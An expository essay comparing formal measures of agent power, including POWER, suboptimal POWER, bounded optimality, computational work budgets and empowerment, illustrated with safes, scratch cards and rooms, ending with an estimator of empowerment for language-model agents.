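Suppose a second safe displays two new twenty-digit numbers at each attempt and gives the user ten seconds to type four particular digits from the middle of their product. The rule isn't secret and could be printed on the door, but a person couldn't follow it in time, so the policy "multiply the numbers and type those digits" is outside a person's repertoire. The score is again barely above 1/2. A computer would help the person open this safe but not the first one.

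Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for people. Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime still lacks the ability to hit it. Someone choosing from a pack of cards laid face down can pick a card that is red or black, but cannot pick a red one on request, or a black one. The agent at the first safe is in the same position, with 10,000 combinations instead of two colours.

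Lorini, Herzig and colleagues formalize this in a logic in *Grounding power on actions and mental attitudes*. In their example, an agent stands in front of two doors and correctly believes that one of them hides a treasure, but doesn't know which. It correctly believes that some action would get the treasure, but there is no specific action that it can correctly believe would do so. The agent therefore has the opportunity to get the treasure but not the power. On their account, a thief likewise has the power to open a safe only if he knows the combination.

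Their definition also excludes results that would happen whatever the agent did, since nobody has the power to make two and two equal four. Suboptimal POWER does not exclude them, but Brian Barry's 1980 article *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* suggests a way to do so. Barry divided success into luck, which is the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, which is the difference that trying makes. A visitor locked in the cellar has a suboptimal POWER of 1/2, all from luck. If we subtract the 1/2 that an agent would average by acting without regard to its goal, the cellar scores 0, the landing 1/6 and the safe with an unknown code 1/60,000.

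Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove every kind of luck. Lorini and colleagues define a correct belief as one that happens to be true, so an agent that believes without evidence that the treasure is behind the left-hand door has the power to get it if the belief is true. Similarly, an agent that always types 1234 gets the full 2/3 at a safe whose code is 1234. We can detect this luck by testing the agent on 10,000 safes, one for each code, because always typing 1234 opens only one of them. The test has to let the agent's knowledge vary with the code, as it would for an owner who set the code herself. If her memory were fixed at one number, she would also open only one safe in 10,000 and would look just as lucky.

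### Bounds on suboptimal POWER

The repertoire provides a score between suboptimal POWER and POWER. Write Π for the repertoire, and for each goal *R* take the highest value that any policy in it achieves:

$$V^{\Pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma).$$

The supremum, "sup", is the maximum where there is one and otherwise the lowest number that no policy in Π exceeds. Putting this value into the POWER formula gives the score of an agent that could carry out only the policies in Π but always selected the best of them:

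$$\text{POWER}^{\Pi}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^{\Pi}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

If pol returns a policy in Π for every goal, then

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\le\;\text{POWER}^{\Pi}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\le\;\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma).$$

The proof needs only the definitions. Fix a goal *R*. The policy pol(*R*, γ) is one member of Π, so its value is at most the highest in Π. Every member of Π is a policy, so the highest value in Π is at most the highest value of any policy:

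$$V^{\text{pol}}_R(s,\gamma)\;\le\;V^{\Pi}_R(s,\gamma)\;\le\;V^{*}_R(s,\gamma).$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) from all three, averaging over goals and multiplying by the positive factor (1−γ)/γ preserves their order. At γ = 1, the same argument works with long-run average rewards in place of values. The argument also holds for an agent that picks a member of Π at random, because an average of several values cannot exceed the highest of them.

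The condition on pol can fail. A pianist may play a passage fluently from habit but stumble when asked to play it one instruction at a time. In that case, pol returns a policy that she couldn't carry out if told to. More often, the modeller will have defined the repertoire too narrowly. For example, if a chess player's repertoire includes only strategies that need one second of thought per move, but the player in fact takes ten, suboptimal POWER may come out above the supposed limit.

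The middle term splits the shortfall into a part due to execution and a part due to selection.

| Situation | POWER | Best of the repertoire | Suboptimal POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code safe, code known | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Code safe, code unknown | 2/3 | 2/3 | just over 1/2 |
| Multiplication safe | 2/3 | just over 1/2 | just over 1/2 |

The whole shortfall in the second row is a failure of selection, and in the third row it is a failure of execution. This distinction is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. For any one pair of twenty-digit numbers, the right answer is four digits that the person can easily type, so they could open the safe if a friend told them the digits. The policy is out of reach only if it has to work for every pair. The repertoire therefore depends on the range of situations a policy must handle, as well as on the agent.

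### Programs that a given machine can run

For a computer, one can define the repertoire as whatever the hardware can run. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, separate an *agent function*, which gives an action for every possible history of observations, from the program that produces those actions. A machine *M* has a finite set of programs $L_M$. It runs its program for a limited number of instructions between one moment and the next, and an agent function is *feasible* if some program produces it on that machine:

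$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f : f=\text{Agent}(l,M)\ \text{for some}\ l\in L_M\}.$$

Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but to be feasible the output must also arrive when the agent needs it. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move but lose on time under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

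Russell and Subramanian call an agent *bounded-optimal* if its program has the highest expected performance of all those in $L_M$, the set of programs that machine $M$ can run. A personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian could not yet say which.

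In simpler settings, it is possible to identify the best program. For example, a mail-sorting machine has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives, and it may have several decision procedures that differ in speed and quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. The paper gives three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With six seconds available, the machine should run the second procedure, and with seven it should run the third. If the deadline instead falls at random within ten seconds, the third procedure finishes in time for three letters in ten, so its average quality is 0.21. Running all three in order and using the best result so far raises the average to 0.25.

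This definition specifies exactly which policies are in the repertoire and accounts for both time and memory, but it doesn't deal with selection. A program that types the correct four digits fits on almost any machine, so the best program for a particular safe opens it. Russell and Subramanian can handle this missing information by scoring a program over many environments, like the average over possible codes in the first section. That doesn't help with chess, where the best of the 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs counts as available even though the programmer, instead of the player, would now have to search for it, and nobody can find it.

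A measure of power also has to cover many goals, and the definition can be read as allowing a different program for each goal or requiring one program for all of them. Suppose a room contains a hundred safes with different codes, the goal is to open a randomly chosen one, and the machine's memory has room for ten codes. If we choose a new program for each goal, the machine always succeeds, because some program holds the right code. But an agent that runs one program and receives its goal as an input can open only the ten safes whose codes it holds and must guess at the others, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. The score of the best single program is a closer upper limit on what an agent running on that machine can achieve.

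### Strategies short enough to use

We have no list of the programs a person can run, so some researchers limit the complexity of the strategy instead. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano proposed *natural strategies* in 2019. These are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) extends them to environments with chance events and to agents that randomise. It measures a strategy's complexity by the number of symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses.

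One example is a voter in an election where someone may try to coerce her. She scans her ballot if she hasn't yet, enters her vote, and checks the signature that the system attaches to it. She cancels the vote if the check fails and confirms it if the check succeeds, then shreds her receipt. In any other situation, she does nothing. An analyst who knows how complex a strategy voters can manage could ask whether any strategy within that limit protects them. The question is practical because people often ignore a system that is hard to use, even if its design meets every security requirement.

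A limit on policy length accounts for limited memory and the difficulty of following a complicated plan, but it doesn't solve the problem of the scratch card or the safe. If typing a code counts as one action, "always type 7294" is a single rule with the shortest possible condition. So is each of the 9,999 alternatives, so the agent can't use length to choose between them.

Length also depends on the notation. Berthon and colleagues cite a proof that writing a natural strategy as a finite-state machine, another standard notation, can make it exponentially larger. A strategy may therefore be short enough to use in one notation but far too long in the other. Experiments might settle whether a human user could execute it, but the definition doesn't.

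A short strategy in a general programming language may also be very slow to run. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example with a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes to the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The task is to predict one cell after *T* steps. A program that simulates the row needs *T*(*T*+1)/2 updates, which is 524,800 when *T* is 1,024. But whenever *T* is a power of two, the cells in between cancel out, and the answer is the sum of the starting values of the cell itself and the cell *T* places to its right. A program that uses this shortcut needs only one pass along the row. Both programs are short, so a limit on length admits both, even though an agent with little time can use only the faster one. Natural strategies largely avoid this problem because their conditions are simple patterns that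 are quick to check, but a strategy that requires real calculation becomes an enormous list of special cases in this form, as with the multiplication safe.

Dima and Jamroga (2023) object in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* that any particular limit on length is arbitrary. It is unclear, for example, why a ten-symbol recipe for getting an espresso out of a machine would be simple enough but an eleven-symbol recipe too complex.

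### Strategies that stay feasible as the problem grows

Dima and Jamroga limit how fast a strategy's running time can grow as games get larger. They consider a family of games of increasing size and a class of acceptable running times, such as *polynomial time*, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Cryptographers similarly call a cipher secure if no polynomial-time attack can break it. A strategy is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that reads a description of the game and the agent's observations so far and outputs an action. An agent has *uniform* ability if a single such machine is certain to win every game in the family and its running time stays within the class.

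The running example is a coffee machine that serves *n* cups. Alice and then Bob make a series of choices, each time either requesting sugar or skipping. The machine counts the requests and looks up that term of the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Bob's espresso comes with sugar if the number is odd. Two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are never both even, so Bob can ensure he gets sugar by working out the number for the current count at his last turn, then skipping if it is odd or making one more request if it is even.

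The most obvious way to calculate Fibonacci numbers takes exponential time, but storing intermediate results reduces this to linear time. Bob therefore counts as able to calculate them in polynomial time even if he knows only the slow method, because the definition requires only that a fast strategy exist. Dima and Jamroga add that the agent needn't be able to verify that the strategy wins.

They prove that allowing an agent a larger class of running times can give it new abilities, using games built from logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses, such as "*x*₁ is true or *x*₂ is false", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false makes every clause hold. In the game, a refuter secretly picks a clause. A verifier then declares each variable true or false, one at a time, and wins if a declaration makes the secret clause hold. The verifier never learns which clause was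 picked, so it can be sure of winning only by following an assignment that satisfies every clause.

With exponential time, the verifier can try every assignment, so it wins every game whose formula is satisfiable. If one polynomial-time strategy could do the same, we could run it against each clause of any given formula and learn in polynomial time whether the formula is satisfiable. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, the verifier has uniform ability in exponential time but not in polynomial time.

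Dima and Jamroga also define *adaptive* ability, which allows a different machine for each game as long as the running times across the family stay within the class. For every satisfiable formula, there is a small machine that has a satisfying assignment written into it and wins by outputting it, so the verifier does have adaptive ability in polynomial time. But if P ≠ NP, no single polynomial-time machine can find a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula. Adaptive ability therefore corresponds to the repertoire, and uniform ability comes much closer to selection. A security engineer has reason to worry about both, because an attacker with no method that works for every key length might still prepare a new attack each time the defenders lengthen their keys.

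Even uniform ability assumes more knowledge than an agent may have. The Turing machine reads the complete description of the game, which for a safe would include the code that opens it. To represent ignorance, the modeller has to treat the code as another player's secret move, like the refuter's choice of clause. No strategy is then certain to open the safe, so the agent correctly counts as lacking the ability. But because the definition requires certain success, an agent with a one in two chance of guessing the code lacks the ability just as an agent with a one in 10,000 chance does.

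Chess exposes a different weakness, because ordinary chess is a single game of fixed size. Dima and Jamroga prove that if a single agent has a winning strategy in a single finite game, it also has one that runs in time linear in the length of the history. The size of the game counts as a constant, so the strategy may contain an entry for every position. Limiting the agent to linear time, or to any larger class, therefore never removes its power to win such a game, and the weak chess player from the first section once again has the power to win.

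No algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent has uniform ability. Dima and Jamroga prove this by constructing, from a computer program, a family of games that replay longer and longer stretches of the program's run while the agent can only wait. The agent's objective is that the program never halts, so the agent has the ability to achieve it exactly when the program runs forever. Turing's halting theorem rules out an algorithm that decides this for all programs. With two cooperating agents who observe different things, the question is undecidable even for a single game. Berthon and colleagues show, however, that an algorithm can always verify claims about natural strategies, and that for strategies without randomisation the problem is only slightly harder than satisfiability.

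### How much an agent achieves with a given amount of work

A *work budget* is the amount of computation an agent may spend on a task. Instead of choosing one budget and calling everything beyond it impossible, Sunehag records what a system can achieve at each. Take a system in state *r*, where the state includes its program and stored data, and a task τ with several levels of performance. The least work needed to reach level *q* is

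$$w_r^{\tau,q}(\lambda)=\min\{\text{work on input } p:\ |p|\le\lambda\ \text{and the output reaches level } q\}.$$

Here *p* is any extra information the system receives about the task, and λ limits its length. The system's *grasp* at work budget *w* is the set of levels whose least work is at most *w*. Sunehag contrasts grasp with *grind*, which is success that takes a lot of work, and also uses least work to define know-how. A system knows how to do something, relative to a work budget and an input limit, if it can do it within both.

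The limit on extra information exists because a hint can replace work. Sunehag gives the example of a system that searches for the one string of *n* binary digits that a checking program accepts. If the target comes last in the search order, the system needs 2ⁿ tests, and each revealed digit halves that number. For twenty digits, the system needs 1,048,576 tests without help and 1,024 if it is given the first ten.

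The two extremes of λ correspond to repertoire and selection. A four-digit code fits into 14 bits. If λ is 14 or more, the formula takes the minimum over inputs that include the code, so an agent that has never seen the code counts as able to open the safe with hardly any work. If λ is 0, the agent has to find the code on its own. No budget is large enough for that at the safe that allows only one attempt, because the agent can't calculate the code.

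Computation helps once there is something to test. Suppose the agent has an exact simulator of the safe and can try *w* different codes on it, in random order, before its one real attempt. It finds the code with probability *w*/10,000, and if it doesn't, it guesses among the codes it hasn't tried. Its total chance of opening the safe is (*w*+1)/10,000, which gives

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}=\frac12+\frac{w+1}{60{,}000}\qquad(0\le w\le 9{,}999).$$

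Suboptimal POWER thus rises linearly with the number of tests, from just above 1/2 with none to 7/12 with 4,999 and the full 2/3 with 9,999. Sunehag does not combine grasp with POWER, but a curve of this kind describes the agent better than any single point on it. It also shows which improvements are worth making. A computer twice as fast would double the number of tests in a given time, whereas learning the first digit would make the search ten times shorter.

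Sunehag's treatment of language models shows that least work alone can hide a system's failure to select the right output. A language model writes its answer one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, usually with some randomness. In one of Sunehag's examples, two versions of a model need the same work to give a correct answer if the input specifies which tokens to choose. Without that help, one version succeeds in 1 attempt out of 10 and the other in 2 out of 5. To be at least 90% sure of a correct answer, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Sunehag therefore defines a *reliable work budget*, the smallest budget at which the system succeeds with a required probability. Counting repeated attempts this way assumes that something can recognise a correct answer and that a wrong attempt doesn't prevent later ones, as it would with a safe that locks after one mistake.

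It may be impossible to rank two systems without specifying how much work each can do. One chess engine may play better than another with a second per move but worse with an hour, so which is better at chess depends on the time allowed. An upper bound on the least work a system needs to reach a given level is also much easier to find than a lower bound. One successful run proves that the system can reach that level with that much work, but to prove that it can't do so with less, we would have to rule out every run that uses less work, on every permitted input. Failed tests therefore give only weak evidence that something is beyond a system's power.

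### What belongs to the agent

Whichever limit we choose, we first have to decide what the agent consists of. Sunehag calls this choice the *system boundary*. For example, a language model often works inside a controller, a program that writes the model's prompts, checks its answers and determines whether to try again. If the boundary includes both, the controller's work counts towards the budget, and the system produces the prompts itself. If it includes only the model, the prompts are outside help. People who disagree about whether a model "knows" something may have different boundaries in mind.

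Suppose the owner of the safe can't remember the code but keeps it on a slip of paper in her pocket. We can treat the slip as part of her memory, or as part of her surroundings that she knows how to use. Her suboptimal POWER is 2/3 either way (at γ = 1, where the time it takes to read the slip doesn't matter). If an examiner tests her without the slip, her score drops to a little over 1/2, which is the right measure only for an owner who has lost it.

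The boundary does affect how we describe the loss. In his book on power, the philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished *ability* from *ableness*, which also requires the right circumstances. Rich and poor people have the same ability to eat caviar, but only the rich have the ableness, because only they can buy it. If the slip counts as part of the owner, she loses an ability when she loses it. If it counts as part of her surroundings, she keeps the ability to read and type a code but loses the ableness to open the safe. Suboptimal POWER measures ableness, since it always refers to a particular state. Comparing agents' abilities requires putting them in the same state with the same notes and tools.

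Helpers are harder to classify than notes because they may refuse. Suppose a colleague knows the code and will type it only for purposes she approves of. In Turner and colleagues' definition, the environment's response depends on the state and the action, not directly on the agent's goal. If the colleague is part of the environment, the model must therefore include a conversation in which the agent explains its goal, truthfully or not. It is simpler to put both people inside the boundary and let pol return what the pair would do for each goal. If the colleague approves of half of all goals, regardless of how they rank "open" and "shut", the pair scores about 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. But this score measures the pair's power, and attributing it to the agent alone would be misleading if the colleague could withdraw at any time.

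A group can also have a power that none of its members has. If one clerk knows two of the safe's four digits and another knows the other two, either of them alone opens it with probability 1/100, but together they are certain to open it once they exchange digits. Sunehag counts such coordination as part of the group's work, and points out that a group can outperform its members and still need more total work than a single system with all their resources.

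Sunehag cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 software agents had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. The whole collective achieved this with a very large budget, so the result does not show what one agent could prove with 13 million tokens, or with all 130 billion.

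Keeping notes, tools and colleagues available also takes work. Sunehag argues that a budget for a long-running capability has to include upkeep as well as use. If the safe's code changes every month, she can open the safe with the slip in her pocket only as long as she remembers to update the slip.

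## Can power be measured by what an agent can reach instead of by average reward?

POWER and suboptimal POWER both average an agent's success over a goal distribution, which somebody has to choose. Another approach is to ignore goals and look at which future states the agent can bring about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate this with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how owning it would affect the rest of their lives. Most people would also rather be rich, healthy and free than poor, sick and imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think these preferences all reflect the value of keeping one's options open. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this, which they called *empowerment*.

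### Empowerment as a channel capacity

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, possibly with errors, as a telephone line does. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a channel. The input is the agent's next *n* actions, and the output is what its sensors register afterwards. If the sensors show the whole state, empowerment at state *s* is

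$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_n),\qquad I(A^n;S_n)=H(S_n)-H(S_n\mid A^n).$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of actions and $S_n$ is the state *n* steps later. The entropy *H* measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The *mutual information* *I* is how much learning the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the future state. This reduction depends on how often the agent uses each sequence, so the formula takes the maximum over all ways of dividing probability among the sequences. This maximum is the channel's *capacity*.

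In a deterministic world, the actions determine the future state, so $H(S_n\mid A^n)$ is zero. The remaining term, $H(S_n)$, is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and *k* equally likely states have an entropy of log₂ *k*. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *n* steps.

In the house from the first section, a visitor on the landing can reach the studio or the terrace, so empowerment there is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In the cellar it is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. From the hall, one step leads to the cellar or the landing, so one-step empowerment is 1 bit. Two steps lead to the cellar, the studio or the terrace, so two-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

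For a state with *k* lasting alternatives, POWER under uniform rewards is *k*/(*k*+1) and empowerment is log₂ *k*. Both rise with *k*, so they rank such states in the same order, but POWER approaches 1 while empowerment grows by one bit each time *k* doubles.

Noise lowers both measures. Suppose the landing is dark, and a visitor enters the wrong room one time in ten. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, and POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.63. If the visitor enters the wrong room half the time, the choice of door makes no difference, and the landing scores the same as the cellar on both measures.

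The two measures can also disagree. Suppose each door on the landing leads at random to one of two rooms behind it, making four rooms in all. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because the visitor chooses which pair of rooms to enter but not which room within the pair. POWER falls from 2/3 to 37/60, or about 0.62, because each door is now worth the average of two rewards, and these averages differ less than single rewards do. An agent that wants one particular room can no longer be sure of reaching it, and empowerment does not reflect that loss.

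### Horizons and trajectories

Turner and colleagues compare the two measures in an appendix and object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon *n*. An agent's discount factor γ already weighs near states against distant ones, but the empowerment formula doesn't use it. Letting *n* grow without limit doesn't always solve the problem. For example, suppose a visitor starts in a room with two doors, each leading to a balcony whose only exit leads back to the room. After an odd number of steps the visitor can be on either balcony, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number the visitor must be in the room, so it is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore has no limit as *n* grows, whereas POWER under uniform rewards approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

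Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on the final state. Suppose a visitor walks through one of two corridors and then settles in one of two rooms. In one building, each corridor leads to a different room. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because the visitor can always end up in either of two places. But in the second building, a visitor who likes the left corridor and the right-hand room can have both. With γ = 1/2 and uniform rewards, POWER is higher in the second building, at 2/3 compared with 37/60 in the first.

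Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole *trajectory* of states that a stationary policy produces. The first building then has two trajectories and scores 1 bit, and the second has four and scores 2 bits. This also works for the balconies, where the visitor can choose between two trajectories at any horizon. They still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it is based on optimal value.

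### Why reach overstates a bounded agent's power

Neither version solves the problem of the winning scratch card. The capacity at the shop counter is 1 bit, the same as on the landing, because the maximum is taken over distributions that include one picking the winning card half the time and a losing card the other half. A buyer who doesn't know which card wins can't choose that distribution. The capacity is likewise 1 bit for a safe with an unknown code.

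Measuring reach instead of reward doesn't make a measure suitable for bounded agents, because the problem comes from taking a maximum over everything the environment permits. In the environment with five end states, empowerment over two steps is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at the start. Over one step, it is 1 bit at the left junction and 1.58 bits at the right. Empowerment therefore ranks the right junction higher, as POWER does, even for the partly informed agent that can reach only E from there. Counting trajectories gives the same numbers.

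Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the empowerment it would calculate from its own model of the world. The calculated value works better here. If the partly informed agent's model contains no action leading to C or D, its calculated empowerment is 1 bit at the left junction and 0 bits at the right, which ranks the junctions correctly.

But the calculated value is accurate only if the agent's beliefs are true. A visitor who wrongly thinks the cellar has a second exit gets credit for that exit. The calculation also doesn't account for limited computation, so a weak chess player who knows the rules gets credit for every line of play.

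### Restricting what the agent can sense or do

The original definition already counts only differences that the agent's sensors can detect. A visitor who couldn't tell the studio from the terrace would have 0 bits on the landing. Salge and colleagues connect this with evolution, which tends to remove organs that do an animal no good, such as the eyes of fish that live in permanent darkness. Counting only detectable differences can be too strict for a measure of power, because people often affect things they will never see. It also doesn't help with the scratch cards, since any buyer can tell a winning card from a losing one.

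A short horizon excludes distant states, some of which are hard to reach. If each key press counts as one action, a nine-step horizon excludes opening a lock with a ten-digit code. But it also excludes walking ten steps down a corridor. And if typing the whole code counts as one action, it doesn't exclude opening the lock.

A limit on how many action sequences the agent can keep in mind is closer to what a bounded agent needs. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv call their version *impoverished empowerment*, and *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) reprints and criticises the original paper. The agent moves in four directions on a grid with walls, so it has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves. It calculates where each sequence leads, groups sequences with similar outcomes so as to preserve as much information about the final state as possible, and keeps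 one sequence from each group. With a limit of 2 bits, it keeps four sequences.

Keeping only a few sequences also makes longer plans feasible. An agent that wants to plan 15 moves ahead can examine all sequences of five moves, keep 16 of them, extend each by another five moves, and repeat. This takes 33,792 evaluations instead of more than a billion (4¹⁵). In the experiments, the resulting paths led in all four compass directions and to over half of the furthest corners the agent could have reached.

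When the world is deterministic and the limit is tight, the method tends to keep sequences that end where no other sequence does. Anthony points out that this neglects central squares and can keep several sequences that end close together.

Adding noise improves the results. When each move had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the agent tended to choose one sequence for each of the four rooms, because end points that are far apart are harder to confuse. It also learned to use up a move by pushing against a door frame. An ordinary move goes wrong 3.75% of the time, since a quarter of the random replacements match the intended move. A push against the frame goes wrong only 2.5% of the time, because a push in the opposite direction also hits the frame and leaves the agent in place.

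As a measure of power, impoverished empowerment is wrong to limit the agent's memory instead of its search. The agent examines every short sequence with an accurate model before forgetting most of them. It also prefers unique end points, while a searching agent would show the opposite preference. At the right junction, a limit of 1 bit would lead it to keep the single actions for C and D and discard the vast number that lead to E, the only end point the partly informed agent could find.

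Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, limits resources instead. Each action *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), the starting state supplies a budget *r*(*s*₀), and *feasible empowerment* is the capacity over only those sequences of *H* actions that satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}c(a_t)\le r(s_0).$$

Suppose each key press uses one unit of the agent's budget and the safe has a four-digit code. An agent with three units cannot open the safe and scores 0 bits, while an agent with four units scores 1 bit even if it doesn't know the code, because typing the right code uses no more units than typing a wrong one. The budget covers acting but not finding out how to act. Counting the computation needed to find each sequence as well would bring the measure close to the work budgets of the previous section, but Tsiokos does not do this.

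The simple form of the budget also checks a whole sequence against the initial budget, so it may exclude a plan that replenishes its resources along the way. The agent has to choose its sequence in advance and cannot react to what happens. Tsiokos acknowledges that feasible empowerment can therefore come out too high or too low when resources are replenished or costs depend on earlier events.

He also tests for false positives. A system with only one available action correctly scores 0 bits. A system driven by an outside timetable also scores 0 bits when modelled correctly, but it scores 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the timetable for the system's own choice. A capacity calculation can't reveal this mistake, because it takes the list of the agent's actions as given.

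### Measuring what the agent's actions actually change

*Effective empowerment* drops the maximum and uses the agent's actual policy, as suboptimal POWER does. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply it to language models that act over many steps, for example by browsing websites. They define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big],$$

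where $a_t$ is the action that policy π takes in state $s_t$ and $s_*$ is the state at a random later moment. The moment is *k* steps ahead with probability (1−γ)γ^*k*, so γ takes the place of a fixed horizon. The outer average runs over the states the agent actually encounters. The information inside it can be written as an average logarithm:

$$I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_*\mid s_t)}\right].$$

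The ratio is large when the action makes the later state much more likely than it would otherwise have been under the same policy.

The measure works well for the scratch cards. If a buyer picks one of a million cards at random, the choice carries only about 0.00002 bits of information about whether the buyer wins, compared with a capacity of 1 bit. At the right junction, the partly informed agent ends up in E whatever it does, so its score there is practically zero.

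Song and colleagues expect effective empowerment to track an agent's average reward over many goals, and they adapt a theorem by Myers and colleagues to support this. When γ is close to 1, the theorem gives

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi)}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J(\pi),$$

where *J* is the average discounted reward plus a bonus for varying one's actions, and β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. A high score therefore guarantees a certain level of *J*, although part of that may come from the bonus. A low score guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over goals, that the agent can reach every state, and that it chooses better action sequences exponentially more often than worse ones.

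That last assumption excludes some agents that score highly on the measure. With γ = 0.9, a visitor on the landing who wants each room equally often and always enters the one they want scores 0.9 bits. (The missing 0.1 comes from the chance that the random moment is the present, which the action can't affect.) A visitor who tosses a coin also scores 0.9 bits, and so does one who always enters the room they want less. The three visitors' suboptimal POWER is 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Effective empowerment depends on whether the choice of door makes a difference, but not on whether it serves the visitor's goal.

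A fully deterministic policy has the opposite problem. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the action carries no information beyond the state itself. A chess program that always plays the same strong move in each position scores zero, while one that moves at random scores well above zero.

A competent agent gets a positive score only if different goals lead it to act differently in the same state, so the score depends on which goals the experimenter assigns. If half the goals send the visitor to the studio and half to the terrace, the score on the landing is 0.9 bits. If nine in ten send the visitor to the studio, the score falls to 0.42 bits, and if all of them do, it is 0, although the visitor's abilities haven't changed. The recorded state must also exclude the goal. In a deterministic agent, the state and the goal together determine the action, so including the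 goal would bring the score back to zero.

Song and colleagues call the measure goal-agnostic because its calculation uses neither goals nor rewards. But the data used in the calculation still depend on which goals the agent was given when the data were collected. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore give both the same varied set of goals and report which goals they used.

### Estimating it from text

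Counting how often each action leads to each state works only in small environments. It also fails when the agent reads text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but get counted as two. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA to solve both problems.

1. Collect many trajectories from the agent, using varied goals.
2. Pick an observation *o*, the action *a* that followed it, and a later observation *o*\* from the same trajectory.
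3. Use a pretrained language model to turn each text into a short list of numbers, $z_o$, $z_a$ and $z_{o_*}$, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar lists.
4. Train networks φ and ψ to give a high score to the true later observation and low scores to observations from other trajectories. Do this once with the action as an input and once without.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average over the data.

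In symbols, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(z_o,z_a)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*})-\varphi(z_o)^{\top}\psi(z_{o_*})\big].$$

After ideal training, the score with the action approximates log [*P*(*o*\*|*o*,*a*)/*P*(*o*\*)], and the score without it approximates log [*P*(*o*\*|*o*)/*P*(*o*\*)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *P*(*o*\*) and leaves log [*P*(*o*\*|*o*,*a*)/*P*(*o*\*|*o*)], the logarithm in the definition. Real training compares each true observation with a limited number of others, which can bias the estimate. EELMA sometimes returns negative estimates, although mutual information can never be negative.

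The first tests used text versions of two puzzles. In one, GPT-4o-mini had to reach a randomly chosen square in a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to rearrange four disks on three rods, which allow 81 configurations. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with values that Song and colleagues calculated directly by counting transitions, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order. EELMA therefore estimates effective empowerment well in small environments, but these tests didn't examine whether effective empowerment is a good measure of power.

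The scores in the grid made sense. An agent shut in by immovable boxes could move only between two squares and scored very low. It scored higher with an open route, and higher still when it could push the boxes. As Song and colleagues added boxes or disks, the agents' scores fell further below the capacity, and their average rewards fell too. The gap between score and capacity resembles the shortfall in POWER, but even a perfect agent would have such a gap, because its goals needn't lead it to use actions in the proportions that achieve capacity.

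Changes to the agent also had large effects. Without instructions to reason step by step, its score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. When it could remember its last three responses, its Tower of Hanoi score rose from about 0.3 to 0.4. Rewards generally moved in the same direction.

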